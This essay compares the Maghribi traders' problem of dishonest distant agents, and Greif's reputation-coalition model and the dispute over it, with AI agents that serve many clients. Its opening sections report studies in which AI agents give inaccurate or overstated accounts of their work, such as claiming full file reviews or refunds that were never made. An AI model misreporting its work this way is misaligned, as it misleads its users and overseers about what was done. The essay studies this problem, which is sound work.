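# Can Shared Reputation Systems Discipline AI Agents That Act for Many Principals?

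## What problem do a medieval merchant and the user of an AI agent share?

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could sell goods in Sicily by shipping them to an agent in Palermo, who sold them and sent back a written account of the proceeds. The Maghribi traders, Jewish traders from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, did business this way all over the Mediterranean. The arrangement saved the merchant a voyage, but he had to rely on the agent's account. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) points out that the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

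The user of an AI agent often depends on the agent's report, as the merchant depended on a letter. An AI agent is an AI model equipped to carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose a company asks one to review every file of a payments program before release, and it reports a complete review. Unless somebody checks its work, the company has only the report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to agents built on twelve models. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, although a single line was enough for a file to count as touched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the untouched files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that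 had touched every file.

A shared reputation system is one possible solution in both cases. It pools what many clients have seen of an agent, so an agent that cheats one client loses business with the others. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribi traders controlled their agents this way, through a group he called a coalition. His account is more disputed than the underlying problem. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that any such coalition existed, and Greif (2012) rejects their criticism in detail in *The Maghribi traders*.

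### Hidden action and commitment

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) gives the usual economic account of how an agent can fail to serve the principal's interests. In what Arrow calls hidden action, the agent chooses an action that affects them both, the principal cannot observe it, and the outcome depends only partly on it. If the price in Palermo depended only on the agent's conduct, the merchant could infer the conduct from the price. But the market also affects the price, so a low figure may mean that the agent stole or that the market had a bad month.

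The order of events makes it worse, because the merchant ships first and the agent decides what to report once he has the money. Unless something later will make him regret cheating, he does better by cheating. A merchant who foresees this keeps his goods at home, and then the agent loses too, because he would gladly have worked honestly for a fee. The agent needs a way to promise credibly, before he receives the goods, that he will not cheat once he has them. This is the commitment problem. A letter promising honesty does not solve it, because a dishonest agent can write the same letter.

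The company selling an AI agent is in a similar position. It wants clients to hand over a task, and perhaps passwords and a budget, before they have seen any work. A client who doesn't believe the agent's reports can check everything, but this uses up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. In one session, the agent said it had repaired a database's start-up routine, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new code discarded every instruction it should have run. When users challenged a claim and the agent admitted the fault, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13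 minutes of recorded agent time.

The man in Palermo keeps the difference, whereas a coding agent gains nothing it can spend by falsely claiming to have read a file. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, as a final report that contradicts the agent's own record of its actions. The damage to the client may be the same in both cases, but the choice of remedy depends a good deal on whether anyone profits from the false report, and whether that party would behave differently if it stopped being profitable.

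### Monitoring, law, honesty and reputation

The most direct remedy is to watch the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives some idea of how much this might help, based on 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents in a public test. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to his card, but the database has no record of the refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, where only the agent can act on the records. The figure was 3% for failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer can check the outcome independently. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani wants more settings of this kind studied before anyone draws a causal conclusion.

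The modern client has one large advantage over the merchant, because software can record every step an agent takes. But someone still has to have the record and read it. When Advani asked AI models to judge from the records whether a task had succeeded, the best of them scored 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The models tended to trust confident closing messages. Yang and colleagues used a newer model and made it compare each claim with the evidence. Their detector scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1), about 13 points above the same model given a one-line request. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but monitoring seems to be getting easier for whoever holds the records. The client does not always hold them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 10 gave detailed traces of their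 actions.

The law punishes cheating after the fact. Edwards and Ogilvie observe that even where courts work well, litigation is expensive and many facts are hard to prove, so people use other methods first and go to court as a last resort. Distance makes proof even harder. The client of an AI agent also cannot sue the model and has to find a responsible company behind it. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) doubts that the conventional tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale no human agent approaches.

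Honesty would make other safeguards unnecessary. Arrow, writing about doctors and other professionals, thought that much of their good conduct came from ethics absorbed during their education, with formal punishment and reputation in support. An AI agent's closest equivalent to that education is the training its developer gives the model, and the figures from Smyth and colleagues suggest that in the autumn of 2026 this training still fell well short of making agents honest.

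Reputation deters cheating by putting future business at risk. It can work in two ways. To illustrate them, suppose Ephraim, Nissim and Yusuf all use the same agent in Palermo and take turns shipping to him, one each season. Each job earns the agent 10 dinars more than he could make elsewhere. A dinar next season is worth 0.9 of a dinar today. He can take an extra 50 dinars now by cheating Nissim.

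Economists call reputation bilateral when only Nissim, whom the agent cheated, stops hiring him. The agent then loses 10 dinars every third season, which is worth 10 × 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9³), or about 27 dinars today, so he cheats. Reputation is multilateral when Ephraim and Yusuf also stop hiring him, although he never cheated them. He then loses 10 dinars every season, which is worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 90 dinars today, so honesty pays.

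The second result depends on news travelling fast. If word of the fraud takes two seasons to spread, the agent can also cheat Ephraim and Yusuf before anyone stops hiring him. He then takes about 135 dinars, in today's value, and gives up about 73. Edwards and Ogilvie, following the economist Avinash Dixit, note that multilateral punishment requires information to reach the whole group quickly and accurately, while bilateral punishment requires only that the victim know. Multilateral punishment also requires Ephraim and Yusuf to have a reason to turn away an agent who hasn't harmed them, and Greif built his model to supply that reason.

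### Who stands behind an AI agent

In Palermo one man had the skill, the memory and the financial interest, whereas with an AI agent these are in separate places. An AI agent consists of a model, instructions, a store of memory, tools such as a browser or a payment service, and the software that connects them. The developer trains the model, and the operator configures an agent built on it and offers or runs that agent. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT Agent. The Breeze agents of HubSpot, a business software company, are more typical of what a firm might buy. They run on OpenAI's models and HubSpot's platform, and the business that uses them fills in the instructions. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform and the business each control part of the result and neither can fully see what the other has contributed.

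Almost all of the 30 agents in their survey rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A single model can therefore work for many principals at the same time, through operators who compete with each other. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) studied one consequence in a simulated labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. When they let agents take on more jobs at once, the agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work. The Gini coefficient (0 for equal shares, 1 when one party takes everything) was 0.70 with only one type of job, but fell to 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each.

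In a shared reputation system, evidence about a model that serves thousands of clients should build up much faster than evidence about a man who handles one cargo a season. But a fault in that model can affect thousands of clients before the first complaint appears, just as the Palermo agent can cheat all three merchants before the news spreads. It is also far from clear whether the complaint belongs on the record of the model, the configured agent or the operator.

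### Choosing an agent and deterring one

People use reputation for two purposes, selection and deterrence. Selection means helping a principal pick a good agent. It addresses what Arrow calls hidden information: the agent or its maker knows things about the agent's quality that the principal does not. Deterrence means giving the agent or its owner a reason to behave well on a job it already has.

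The simulated market of Chiu and colleagues has both jobs in one number. Each agent carries a public score estimating how well it will perform, based on its past work, and the market ranks bids by

score = (reputation)^0.6 × (price ÷ budget)^−0.4.

Reputation here guides the choice of agent. In most of the experiments the fee was fixed in advance, so the only penalty for bad work was losing future jobs. Under the formula, an agent whose reputation halves has to cut its price by about 65% to keep the same score, which gives a sense of how large that penalty might be.

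Selection can work even on an agent that doesn't care about its record or know it has one, as long as agents differ and the record captures the difference. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 36 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 5 ended in a misleading report, compared with 75 of 100 with GPT-5.6-luna on the same tasks. A client who could see those figures would have good reason to prefer Opus 5, but would still receive a misleading report more than a third of the time. Selection can only choose among the available agents. To improve them, the record has to matter to somebody who can change them, which requires deterrence, or at least commercial pressure on the developer and the operator.

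### What a reputation system needs

Five conditions have to hold before a shared reputation can deter cheating. Selection can get by with less.

1. A lasting identity. The merchants must be able to recognise the man who cheated Nissim when he next offers his services. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI agents: where resetting an identity is cheap enough, the loss of a reputation need not be permanent, and reputation alone may fail to discipline anyone.

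2. Observed conduct. Somebody has to find out what the agent did, and find out in time. A user whose complaint appears in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files without its update, despite having reported otherwise. If that user had rated the agent on delivery, the rating would have been wrong.

3. Shared information. Nissim's discovery protects Ephraim and Yusuf only if it reaches them before they ship, and only if they can tell a true accusation from a malicious one.

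4. A credible sanction. The other merchants must actually refuse to hire the cheat, even when he is cheap or the only good agent in port. A threat that everyone expects them to abandon will not deter him.

5. Someone who minds the loss. The Palermo agent lived on his fees, so losing them hurt. An AI model has no fees to live on. If anybody minds, it is presumably the operator or the developer, and then the threat works only as far as that company can change what the agent does and expects to lose more from a bad record than it would spend on making the change.

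## How could a community of merchants keep distant agents honest?

The threat of losing three clients restrains the agent in Palermo only if Ephraim and Yusuf turn him away after he cheats Nissim. Greif's first article on the subject, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), described the coalition and the premium over outside pay that kept its agents honest. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) provided the formal model, which treats hiring as a repeated game, where players face the same choices again and can respond to what happened before. The chapter *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* in Greif's 2006 book compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa.

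Greif assumes that all agents are alike and that each cheats whenever cheating pays. Merchants therefore learn nothing about an agent's character from his past, and only deterrence can keep him honest. This makes Ephraim's refusal harder to explain, since he cannot be avoiding someone more dishonest than the rest.

### The game

In Greif's model, there are more agents than merchants. Each season a merchant can hire one agent, at a wage the merchant chooses. The agent takes charge of the goods and decides whether to be honest. If he is honest, he earns the wage and the merchant keeps the rest of the gain. If he cheats, he takes more than the wage and the merchant dismisses him. A merchant sometimes has to part with an honest agent too, for example because of a war. Greif calls this forced separation. Unemployed agents look for work each season.

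The symbols below come from the 2006 chapter, but the numbers are invented for illustration and differ from those in the earlier three-merchant example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Gain from a season's trade through an honest agent | 12 dinars |
| κ | What the merchant earns without an agent | 7 dinars |
| α | What the agent takes in a season when he cheats | 10 dinars |
| W | The agent's wage for a season | To be found |
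| δ | Value today of a dinar next season | 0.9 |
| τ | Chance of forced separation in a season | 0.2 |
| h_h | Chance that an unemployed honest agent finds a post in a season | 0.5 |
| h_c | The same chance for a cheat | Depends on the merchants |

The figure of 0.5 fits a community of 100 merchants and 120 agents. Each season, outside events break up 20 of the 100 pairs. Those 20 agents join the 20 who were already idle, so 40 agents compete for 20 posts.

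A merchant can pay an agent up to 5 dinars before he would do better without one. If the agent cheats, the merchant keeps only 2 dinars, so he would rather have no agent than a dishonest one. Greif also allows an unemployed agent some outside income, which raises the wage needed to keep him honest, but the example sets that income at zero.

### The lowest wage that keeps an agent honest

Let V be the value today of holding a post and staying honest in it. Let U_h be the value of looking for work with a clean record, and U_c the value of looking for work after cheating. An honest agent collects his wage, and next season he either still has his post or is looking for another:

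V = W + δ[(1 − τ)V + τU_h]

A job-seeker either finds a post this season or waits and tries again. For an agent of either kind (i stands for h or c) this gives:

U_i = h_i·V / (1 − δ(1 − h_i))

An agent who cheats takes α now and looks for work next season. He prefers honesty as long as:

V ≥ α + δU_c

With the numbers in the table, U_h is 0.909V, and a post is worth about 8.6 times the wage. If no merchant will ever hire a cheat, U_c is zero and V only has to reach 10. A wage of about 1.16 dinars is then enough, and the merchant earns 10.84 dinars, more than the 7 he would make alone.

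If merchants instead hire cheats as readily as honest men, an agent can pocket 10 dinars and still have an even chance of a new post next season, so dismissal hardly hurts him. U_c also rises to 0.909V, V has to reach 55, and the lowest wage that keeps him honest is 6.40 dinars. No merchant can afford that, so trade through agents stops, even though it would benefit everyone.

Small gaps in the punishment also raise the wage needed to keep agents honest. If a cheat has even a one-in-ten chance each season of being hired again, because a merchant hasn't heard about him or because he has changed his name, the wage has to rise to about 2.21 dinars, nearly double. The wage also rises with the sum the agent can steal and the risk of forced separation, and falls as agents become more patient.

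### Why an uninvolved merchant shuns a cheat

Suppose the agent who cheated Nissim now offers his services to Ephraim. Nobody else will hire him. Would 1.16 dinars keep him honest?

A wage of 1.16 dinars a season would not keep the cheat honest, because of the risk of forced separation. Each season there is a one in five chance that some outside event will end his employment. An honest agent who lost his post this way would return to port and probably find another merchant before long, but no one would hire the cheat again. Ephraim's post is therefore worth less to the cheat. At 1.16 dinars a season, a career of honest service to Ephraim is worth about 4.16 dinars to him, and he can get 10 by stealing the cargo. Ephraim would have to pay him 2.80 dinars a season to keep him honest, which is 1.64 more than he would have to pay an agent with a clean record.

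So Ephraim turns the cheat away to save money. He need not feel loyal to Nissim or think the man is a thief by temperament. Nor need he fear punishment, since Greif's merchants don't punish one another for hiring a cheat. Each merchant's refusal to hire the cheat makes him a worse bargain for every other merchant.

The argument would fail without forced separation. A post would last as long as the agent stayed honest, so his prospects elsewhere would not matter, and the cheat and the honest man would both need exactly 1 dinar. Ephraim might still choose the honest man, but he would have no reason to. In his 2006 book, Greif found it unsatisfactory to rest the whole punishment on merchants who are indifferent between the two.

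The saving also depends on the supply of honest agents. In the example, 40 men compete for 20 posts, so Ephraim can easily find an honest one. If every honest agent were busy, he would still gain by hiring the cheat at 2.80 dinars, since he can afford to pay up to 5. In this model, merchants therefore can't credibly threaten to shun a cheat when no other agent is available.

### What each merchant expects of the others

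Ephraim saves money only because he expects the other merchants to shun the cheat. Suppose he instead expects them to ignore an agent's past when they hire. A cheat who loses his post with Ephraim would then find another as easily as an honest man would, so Ephraim would have to pay both the same wage to keep them honest. He would gain nothing by asking what happened to Nissim. Every other merchant reasons the same way, so they all do ignore an agent's past.

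Greif calls this belief "individualistic" and the expectation of general shunning "collectivist". Under both, the cheated merchant dismisses his own agent. The chapter contains a proof that each belief sustains itself if merchants can afford the wage that goes with it. Each is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only his own conduct. A community can therefore stay with the individualistic belief even when every member can see that the collectivist one would be cheaper. A single merchant who starts shunning cheats achieves nothing, because everybody else will still hire them.

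In the basic version of the game, every merchant knows every agent's entire history under either belief. That knowledge lowers the wage only if merchants expect one another to act on it. A public registry of AI agents would face the same difficulty, at least as a deterrent, because the threat of losing other clients depends on what those clients do with the record.

Greif then supposes that merchants must pay a fee each season to join a network whose members share what they know. Under individualistic beliefs nobody joins, because an agent's history doesn't affect the wage needed to keep him honest. Under collectivist beliefs, if a nonmember's complaints never reach the members, his agent can rob him and still find work with them. In the example, the nonmember has to pay his agent about 3.45 dinars to prevent this, compared with 1.16 for a member, so membership is worth up to 2.29 dinars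 a season to him.

The model does not determine which belief a community will hold, so Greif turned to history to explain it. He contrasted the Maghribis with the Genoese in *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society* (Greif, 1994) and developed the contrast in the 2006 chapter. The Maghribis had migrated from Iraq to Tunisia and kept the social ties of an immigrant group, and both the Jewish and the Muslim traditions around them taught that members of a community answer for one another. The number of Genoese traders in each foreign port grew from a few dozen to hundreds by the end of the twelfth century, many people in Genoa were newcomers, and no network carried news between the clans. Greif thinks these conditions inclined the Maghribis towards collectivist beliefs and the Genoese towards individualistic ones. His explanation is plausible but much looser than the model, and Edwards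 and Ogilvie dispute the contrast itself.

### Would the victim dismiss the cheat?

Greif's wage difference explains why Ephraim will not hire the cheat, but not why Nissim should fire him. Harbord (2006) noticed in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* that the punishment may therefore never begin.

Suppose that each merchant can see only what his own agent does. After the theft, only Nissim knows that his agent is a cheat. If Nissim says nothing and keeps him on, the agent's prospects are the same as before, because he can still find work elsewhere if a war separates them. Paying him 1.16 dinars will therefore keep him honest from now on, as it would a replacement. Nissim would gain nothing by changing agents, so he prefers to keep this one if finding and settling in a replacement costs anything.

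Every agent can work this out in advance and expects to keep his post even if he steals, so he cheats. Merchants foresee the cheating and hire nobody. Harbord shows that in these conditions any cost of changing agents, however small, destroys the arrangement.

Greif answered this in the 2006 book by assuming that everybody sees the fraud. Nissim's agent would then be known as a cheat and need a wage of 2.80 dinars, and Nissim would replace him if the cost of doing so was small compared with the higher wage. Harbord doubts that the Maghribis could watch one another's agents so closely. In one letter, a trader tells his correspondent who owns a consignment and adds that "no one knows this except myself". In another, a man in a lawsuit regrets that his opponent's behaviour has forced him to make it public. Neither remark would make much sense if the traders already knew one another's business.

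Harbord does not let Nissim conclude that a man who has robbed him once will do it again. In a model where all agents are alike and nobody cheats in equilibrium, a theft carries no information about the thief, and one could justify almost any outcome by choosing what the victim infers from it. Real merchants presumably did draw conclusions about character. If they did, the objection is much weaker, but so is Greif's claim to have explained the shunning without such conclusions.

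### Letting the cheat pay his way back

Harbord repaired the model by adding a practice Greif had reported but left out. The traders shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim, then did business with him again. In one of the letters, a trader reports releasing his agent from a debt for a payment of 100 dinars and asks his correspondent to take note.

In Harbord's version, an agent who has cheated can keep his post by paying compensation at once. If he refuses, Nissim dismisses him and announces the fraud, and no merchant will hire him until he pays. The most he will pay at once is the value of the future he would otherwise lose, 8.84 dinars in the example. That is exactly enough to remove the profit from cheating, because an agent who steals 10 dinars and pays back 8.84 keeps 1.16, the wage he would have earned honestly.

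Nissim now has a reason to dismiss an agent who won't pay. A dismissed agent does best to buy his way back next season, when the price will be 9.09 dinars, the value of looking for work with a clean record. That payment is worth 8.18 dinars to Nissim today, so he will dismiss the agent as long as a replacement costs him less than that. His willingness to dismiss no longer depends on his being indifferent to the trouble of finding someone new, and the other merchants need to know only what he tells them.

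The repair gives the merchant a reason to lie, because Nissim could accuse an honest agent and collect 8.84 dinars on top of his usual profit. Harbord assumes that a merchant caught in such a lie loses the community's protection for one season, so his own agent can rob him freely. With the numbers used here, false accusations become unprofitable only if the community discovers about half of them. Greif reports that Maghribi agents did important business in front of other members of the coalition and named these witnesses in their letters. Harbord points out that the witnesses protected the agent as much as the merchant.

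As long as each merchant can tell whether his own agent has cheated, compensation and permanent exclusion lead to the same wage and the same amount of trade. Nobody cheats under either rule, so nobody has to pay compensation or is excluded. The rules differ when merchants can make mistakes. Suppose that in 5% of seasons an agent loses his cargo at sea and cannot prove it. The merchants cannot excuse every such loss, or agents would invent shipwrecks. Under permanent exclusion, honest agents then constantly risk ruin, and they need a wage of about 1.61 dinars instead of 1.16. The community also loses about five agents a season through no fault of their own. It began with only 20 more agents than merchants, so the surplus is gone after four seasons. Unless outsiders join, there are soon too few acceptable agents for all the merchants, who can then no longer credibly threaten exclusion.

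Compensation keeps these men in the community. Harbord shows that it can also support larger shipments, if sending more goods adds more to what an agent can steal than to the gains from honest trade. But agents sometimes have to pay for losses they did not cause. In the example, such an agent owes about 8.39 dinars, more than five seasons' wages. Harbord assumes that agents can find the money, though a man who lives on his fees might well be unable to.

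Permanent exclusion may also be harsher than what people choose when they are unsure whether an agent cheated. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2019) tested this with a trust game in *Exchange in the absence of legal enforcement*. A bad result could come from cheating or bad luck, and principals could punish agents who had failed someone else. A modest amount of uncertainty made the players better off overall, because principals were more willing to trust agents with bad reputations.

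### The merchant's own capital as a bond

Many Maghribi agents were also merchants with goods and money in other people's hands, so they risked more than their wages if they cheated. Other traders could retaliate against a dishonest agent's own business. A merchant from Tunisia, accused of cheating in 1041–42, complained that "whoever owed [me money] conspired to keep it from [me]".

Greif builds this into the collectivist belief. Traders expect that nobody will punish an agent for cheating a merchant who has himself cheated. A trader who steals from Nissim can therefore no longer rely on the community to protect his own shipments. He has to pay his agents more to keep them honest, or do without them, and either way his capital earns less. Greif describes that capital as a bond, in the sense of a deposit which the trader forfeits by cheating. In the notation of the chapter, a man who is both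 merchant and agent stays honest if:

V_h^a + (γ − W)/(1 − δ) ≥ α + (γ − W) + V_c^m + V_c^a

The left side contains the value of his honest work as an agent and the value of all his future profits as a merchant. The right side contains the sum he steals, this season's profit on his own goods, and what he can still earn afterwards as a merchant (V_c^m) and as an agent (V_c^a). For someone who is only an agent, the condition is V_h^a ≥ α + V_c^a. Under collectivist beliefs, an agent who is also a merchant damages his own future trading profits by cheating, so he will stay honest for a lower wage, and other merchants prefer to hire him.

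The wage can even fall to zero. The traders often used what historians call a formal friendship, in which two men in different ports handled each other's goods without pay. The historian S. D. Goitein, whom Greif cites, estimated that about half of the business dealings in the surviving papers were of this kind. Harbord's model explains how this could work. Suppose each friend makes 12 dinars a season on his own goods while the other looks after them, and 7 if he trades alone. A man who robs his friend gains 10 dinars now. If the whole community then refuses to deal with him, he loses 5 dinars in every later season, which is worth 45 dinars to him now. That is more than he gains, so he stays honest without a wage. The loss would be much smaller if he could easily find another friend, so even this private arrangement depends on how other traders would respond.

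Under individualistic beliefs, wealth has the opposite effect. A merchant who cheats while working as an agent still pays his own agents the same wage, so cheating doesn't put his capital at risk. But his capital gives him an income to fall back on if he is dismissed, so he needs a higher wage to stay honest. Merchants therefore prefer to hire agents with no capital of their own.

Greif's counts fit this pattern. Among 119 Maghribi traders who appear more than once in a set of 175 letters, almost 70% acted both as merchants and as agents. In the records of a mid-twelfth-century Genoese notary, only 21% of 190 trading families did both. Counting by family should make mixed roles look more common, since one member may have sent goods abroad while another carried them. The real gap could therefore be wider. But the sources are not very comparable. Private letters mention many small favours between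 colleagues, and a notary had no reason to draw up a contract for an unpaid service.

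## Did the Maghribi traders rely on reputation or on courts?

Greif's model explains how merchants could have kept distant agents honest by shunning known cheats. Scholars disagree widely about whether the Maghribi traders' papers show that they did this.

### The papers from Fustat

Almost everything historians know about the traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. The congregation put discarded writings there if they might contain the name of God. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that, unlike other genizas, this one also held many secular papers, including business letters, court records and prescriptions. The letters are typically in Arabic written in Hebrew characters.

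The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about the affairs of known traders, most of them letters between merchants and agents. Greif's 2012 article, *The Maghribi traders*, counts 55 accounts and 26 court documents among them, though a later page gives 29 court documents for the main part of the collection alone. Nobody deposited the papers systematically, and they don't include any trader's complete correspondence. They also over-represent traders who joined the synagogue where they were left.

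Some of the most useful evidence would never have been written down. A merchant who heard bad news about an agent and chose someone else had no need to write about it, and no clerk recorded a quarrel that two men settled in private. Gaps in the Geniza are therefore weak evidence against either side.

The two sides also had different training for reading the documents. Greif wrote his master's thesis on the documents under Gil. Edwards and Ogilvie used published translations and had a colleague translate some letters from Hebrew, and Gil read a draft of their paper. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif (2008) objects that neither Edwards nor Ogilvie reads Hebrew. Part of the argument does depend on how single words are translated.

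### How the criticism changed

Edwards and Ogilvie called Greif's account "untenable" in the first version of their paper, in March 2008. They argued that the Maghribis had plenty of legal help. A trader could sue in a Jewish court, and if that failed, he could turn to a Muslim judge or the ruler's officials. Many traders formed partnerships, which set out what each man invested, how they shared profits and when they rendered accounts. Goitein had written that overseas trade rested largely on trust and friendship, but that one or more partnerships usually accompanied this informal cooperation. Edwards and Ogilvie also found Maghribis doing business with outsiders, and said that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work.

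Greif replied within four months. He complained that his critics treated any use of a court as evidence that courts controlled agents. Many of their cases concerned the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a court whether or not anybody had cheated. He also found that other examples did not support their claims. Edwards and Ogilvie had written that soldiers collected debts in conflicts between Maghribi merchants, based on two incidents. In one, the crew of a Muslim ship sent soldiers after a Maghribi who was late in paying them, apparently without a court's involvement. The letter describing the other is in poor condition, and the money may have been owed to a government officer.

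Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* distinguishes three positions that his critics have held. By his account, they argued in 2008 that the Maghribis enforced contracts mainly through the legal system, and in 2009 that the Maghribis used the legal system alongside reputation and repeated dealings between the same two people. In 2012 Edwards and Ogilvie held that the evidence was too thin to say how much courts mattered, but that traders used them as a last resort.

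Edwards and Ogilvie's abstract of their 2012 article fits his description of the third position. They write that the traders "combined reputation-based sanctions with legal mechanisms", much as European merchants did. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts, but say it differed from Greif's coalition "in neither being exclusive nor having a clearly defined membership".

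Greif complains in *The Maghribi traders* that his critics first accused him of misrepresenting the documents and then, after he answered, claimed that the documents misrepresented reality. The two objections do differ, but critics who lose an argument about examples may fairly fall back on a weaker claim, and their 2012 claim is harder to refute than their 2008 one.

Part of the dispute is over what Greif originally claimed. He denies ever describing an exclusive group that practised collective ostracism. He says his model predicts that members would hire a few outside agents. They would hire only a few because an outsider cannot hope for more work from members, so he has less to lose by cheating and costs more to keep honest. But in Greif's 1989 definition, each merchant in the coalition "will employ only member agents" and never hires a man who has cheated another member, so his critics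 had some reason to think he meant a closed group.

### Abun ben Sadaqa

In 1989 Greif reported that Abun ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi trader's money, and that merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped using him as their agent. He added that nobody had charged Abun in court.

Edwards and Ogilvie disputed nearly all of this, according to Greif's summary of their case in *The Maghribi traders*. They saw evidence of a court in the letter itself, where Abun curses whoever wrote to his correspondent based on something heard in the "court" of the head of the Jerusalem yeshiva, the Jewish authority there. They thought the charge was robbing the government, and they doubted that the injured man, whom Abun calls an elder, was a trader. They placed the people who reprimanded Abun 315 miles away, much closer than Sicily.

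Abun's word for the court is *majlis*. Greif explains that it meant any place where people gathered, such as a courtyard, a reception hall or a synagogue, and that the term for a court of law was *beit din*. Gil had mistakenly translated *majlis* as a court of law, and a later editor replaced this with the ambiguous "court". Greif concedes in a footnote that judges could sit in a *majlis*, but sees no sign that they did here. His argument seems stronger, because Abun is complaining about talk he considers unfair, and an audience hall is at least as likely a place for it as a courtroom. The charge of robbing the government also looks doubtful, because Abun asks what would happen if such rumours reached the authorities, so presumably they hadn't.

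Greif's evidence for Sicily is weaker. Abun's correspondent, Hayyim, came from Palermo, and letters to him there used to go through Alexandria. Greif finds it hard to believe that Hayyim told his relatives in Sicily nothing, even if he was in Alexandria at the time. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that merchants in Sicily had stopped dealing with Abun.

The more important question is whether people who had lost nothing punished Abun. He writes that Hayyim is ashamed to receive his letters and that no one has been repudiated as much as he has. In another letter he says that nobody in those lands will go into business with him. Greif counts Hayyim's shame among the reactions of uninvolved people. Yet Greif also accepts Gil's view that the missing money belonged to the estate of a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem, and in a footnote he names this man as Hayyim's father.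 If so, Hayyim was presumably an heir to the money, and he was cold to Abun as a victim would be. The remaining evidence of multilateral punishment is then Abun's vivid complaints about everybody else, written when he wanted sympathy.

Jessica Goldberg, a historian of the Geniza merchants, also thought that the affair had cut Abun off from other traders. In a passage that Greif quotes from her 2005 doctoral thesis, she writes that Abun cleared his name but still had little success in keeping or extending his network.

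### Yahya ben Musa and three smaller cases

Yahya ben Musa of al-Mahdiyya was the Tunisian merchant who complained, in a letter from about 1040, that his debtors were withholding payment. In an appeal to a court in Fustat, also from about 1040, Ya'qub ibn 'Allan said that Yahya, his agent, had failed to send him the proceeds of a sale.

In Greif's summary, the critics thought that the hostility towards Yahya followed the arrival of a power of attorney, which they connected with a separate debt, and had nothing to do with his work as an agent. They also thought that the money people withheld was owed to his late father's estate. *The Maghribi traders* answers the first point by showing that Ya'qub appears in both documents, under an honorific name in the letter, and that Goitein called him Yahya's chief opponent. But the power of attorney came with a letter from a different man, whom Goitein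 considered a creditor and Gil did not, so it remains uncertain what set people against Yahya.

The critics read the passage about the estate correctly. Greif put "me" in square brackets in his version of Yahya's complaint because he had altered the text, and he says he saw no point in separating the son's own obligations from inherited ones. Yahya would presumably have felt the loss either way, but money withheld from a dead man's estate is an imperfect example of an agent losing his own capital by cheating.

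They also disagree about the court. Ya'qub had appealed to it several times without result. He then threatened that unless the court settled the matter, he would publicize Yahya's conduct among Jewish communities in east and west, above all in Jerusalem, where almost every community had representatives. Greif infers that the court could not make Yahya pay and that Ya'qub trusted publicity more. Yahya's letter gives Greif some support, since Yahya says his only wish is to clear his name. But he also promises to do whatever the court decides if his opponents sue him.

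Neither man seems to have treated courts and reputation as alternatives. Ya'qub threatened publicity during a court appeal, and the mere arrival of a legal document turned people against Yahya. Ya'qub had a reputation too, and the leader of the North African Jews comforted Yahya by saying that people would remember Ya'qub's similar behaviour in the past. Yahya's name later appears on a list of people who received communal charity, but nobody knows whether this affair ruined him.

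Greif's other three examples are weaker evidence. A trader in Qayrawan, in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. One translation has "everyone here", which would confine the news to one town, but Greif says Goitein added the word "here". In Palermo, a merchant defended the local agent of Nahray ben Nissim, a leading trader in Fustat, and wrote that the quarrel worried everyone. Greif thinks people were worried because an agent with a bad name would cost all his clients more to keep honest. The critics thought the agent was a semi-public representative of absent merchants.

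In the last example, Khalluf ben Musa, also in Palermo, sold an associate's pepper cheaply for fear of arousing suspicion. He later got a better price for his own pepper and shared the gain, although he had no legal obligation to. Because he was planning to do less business with the associate, Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation with others. The critics think he wanted a smooth end to an unsatisfactory partnership, and cite a later lawsuit between the two. Gil dates the lawsuit twelve years after the sale, which weakens the connection between them, but Khalluf could still have had either motive, or both.

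### Counting lawsuits

Greif found few traders who sued their agents, although one might expect such suits if traders controlled their agents through the courts. Gil's main collection has 745 documents, of which 29 are court documents. Seventeen of these have nothing to do with trade, including 13 that concern estates. Six are contracts for partnerships and debts, three record disputes between merchants and agents, and three more might be connected with such disputes. By this count, agency disputes account for at most about 0.8% of the collection.

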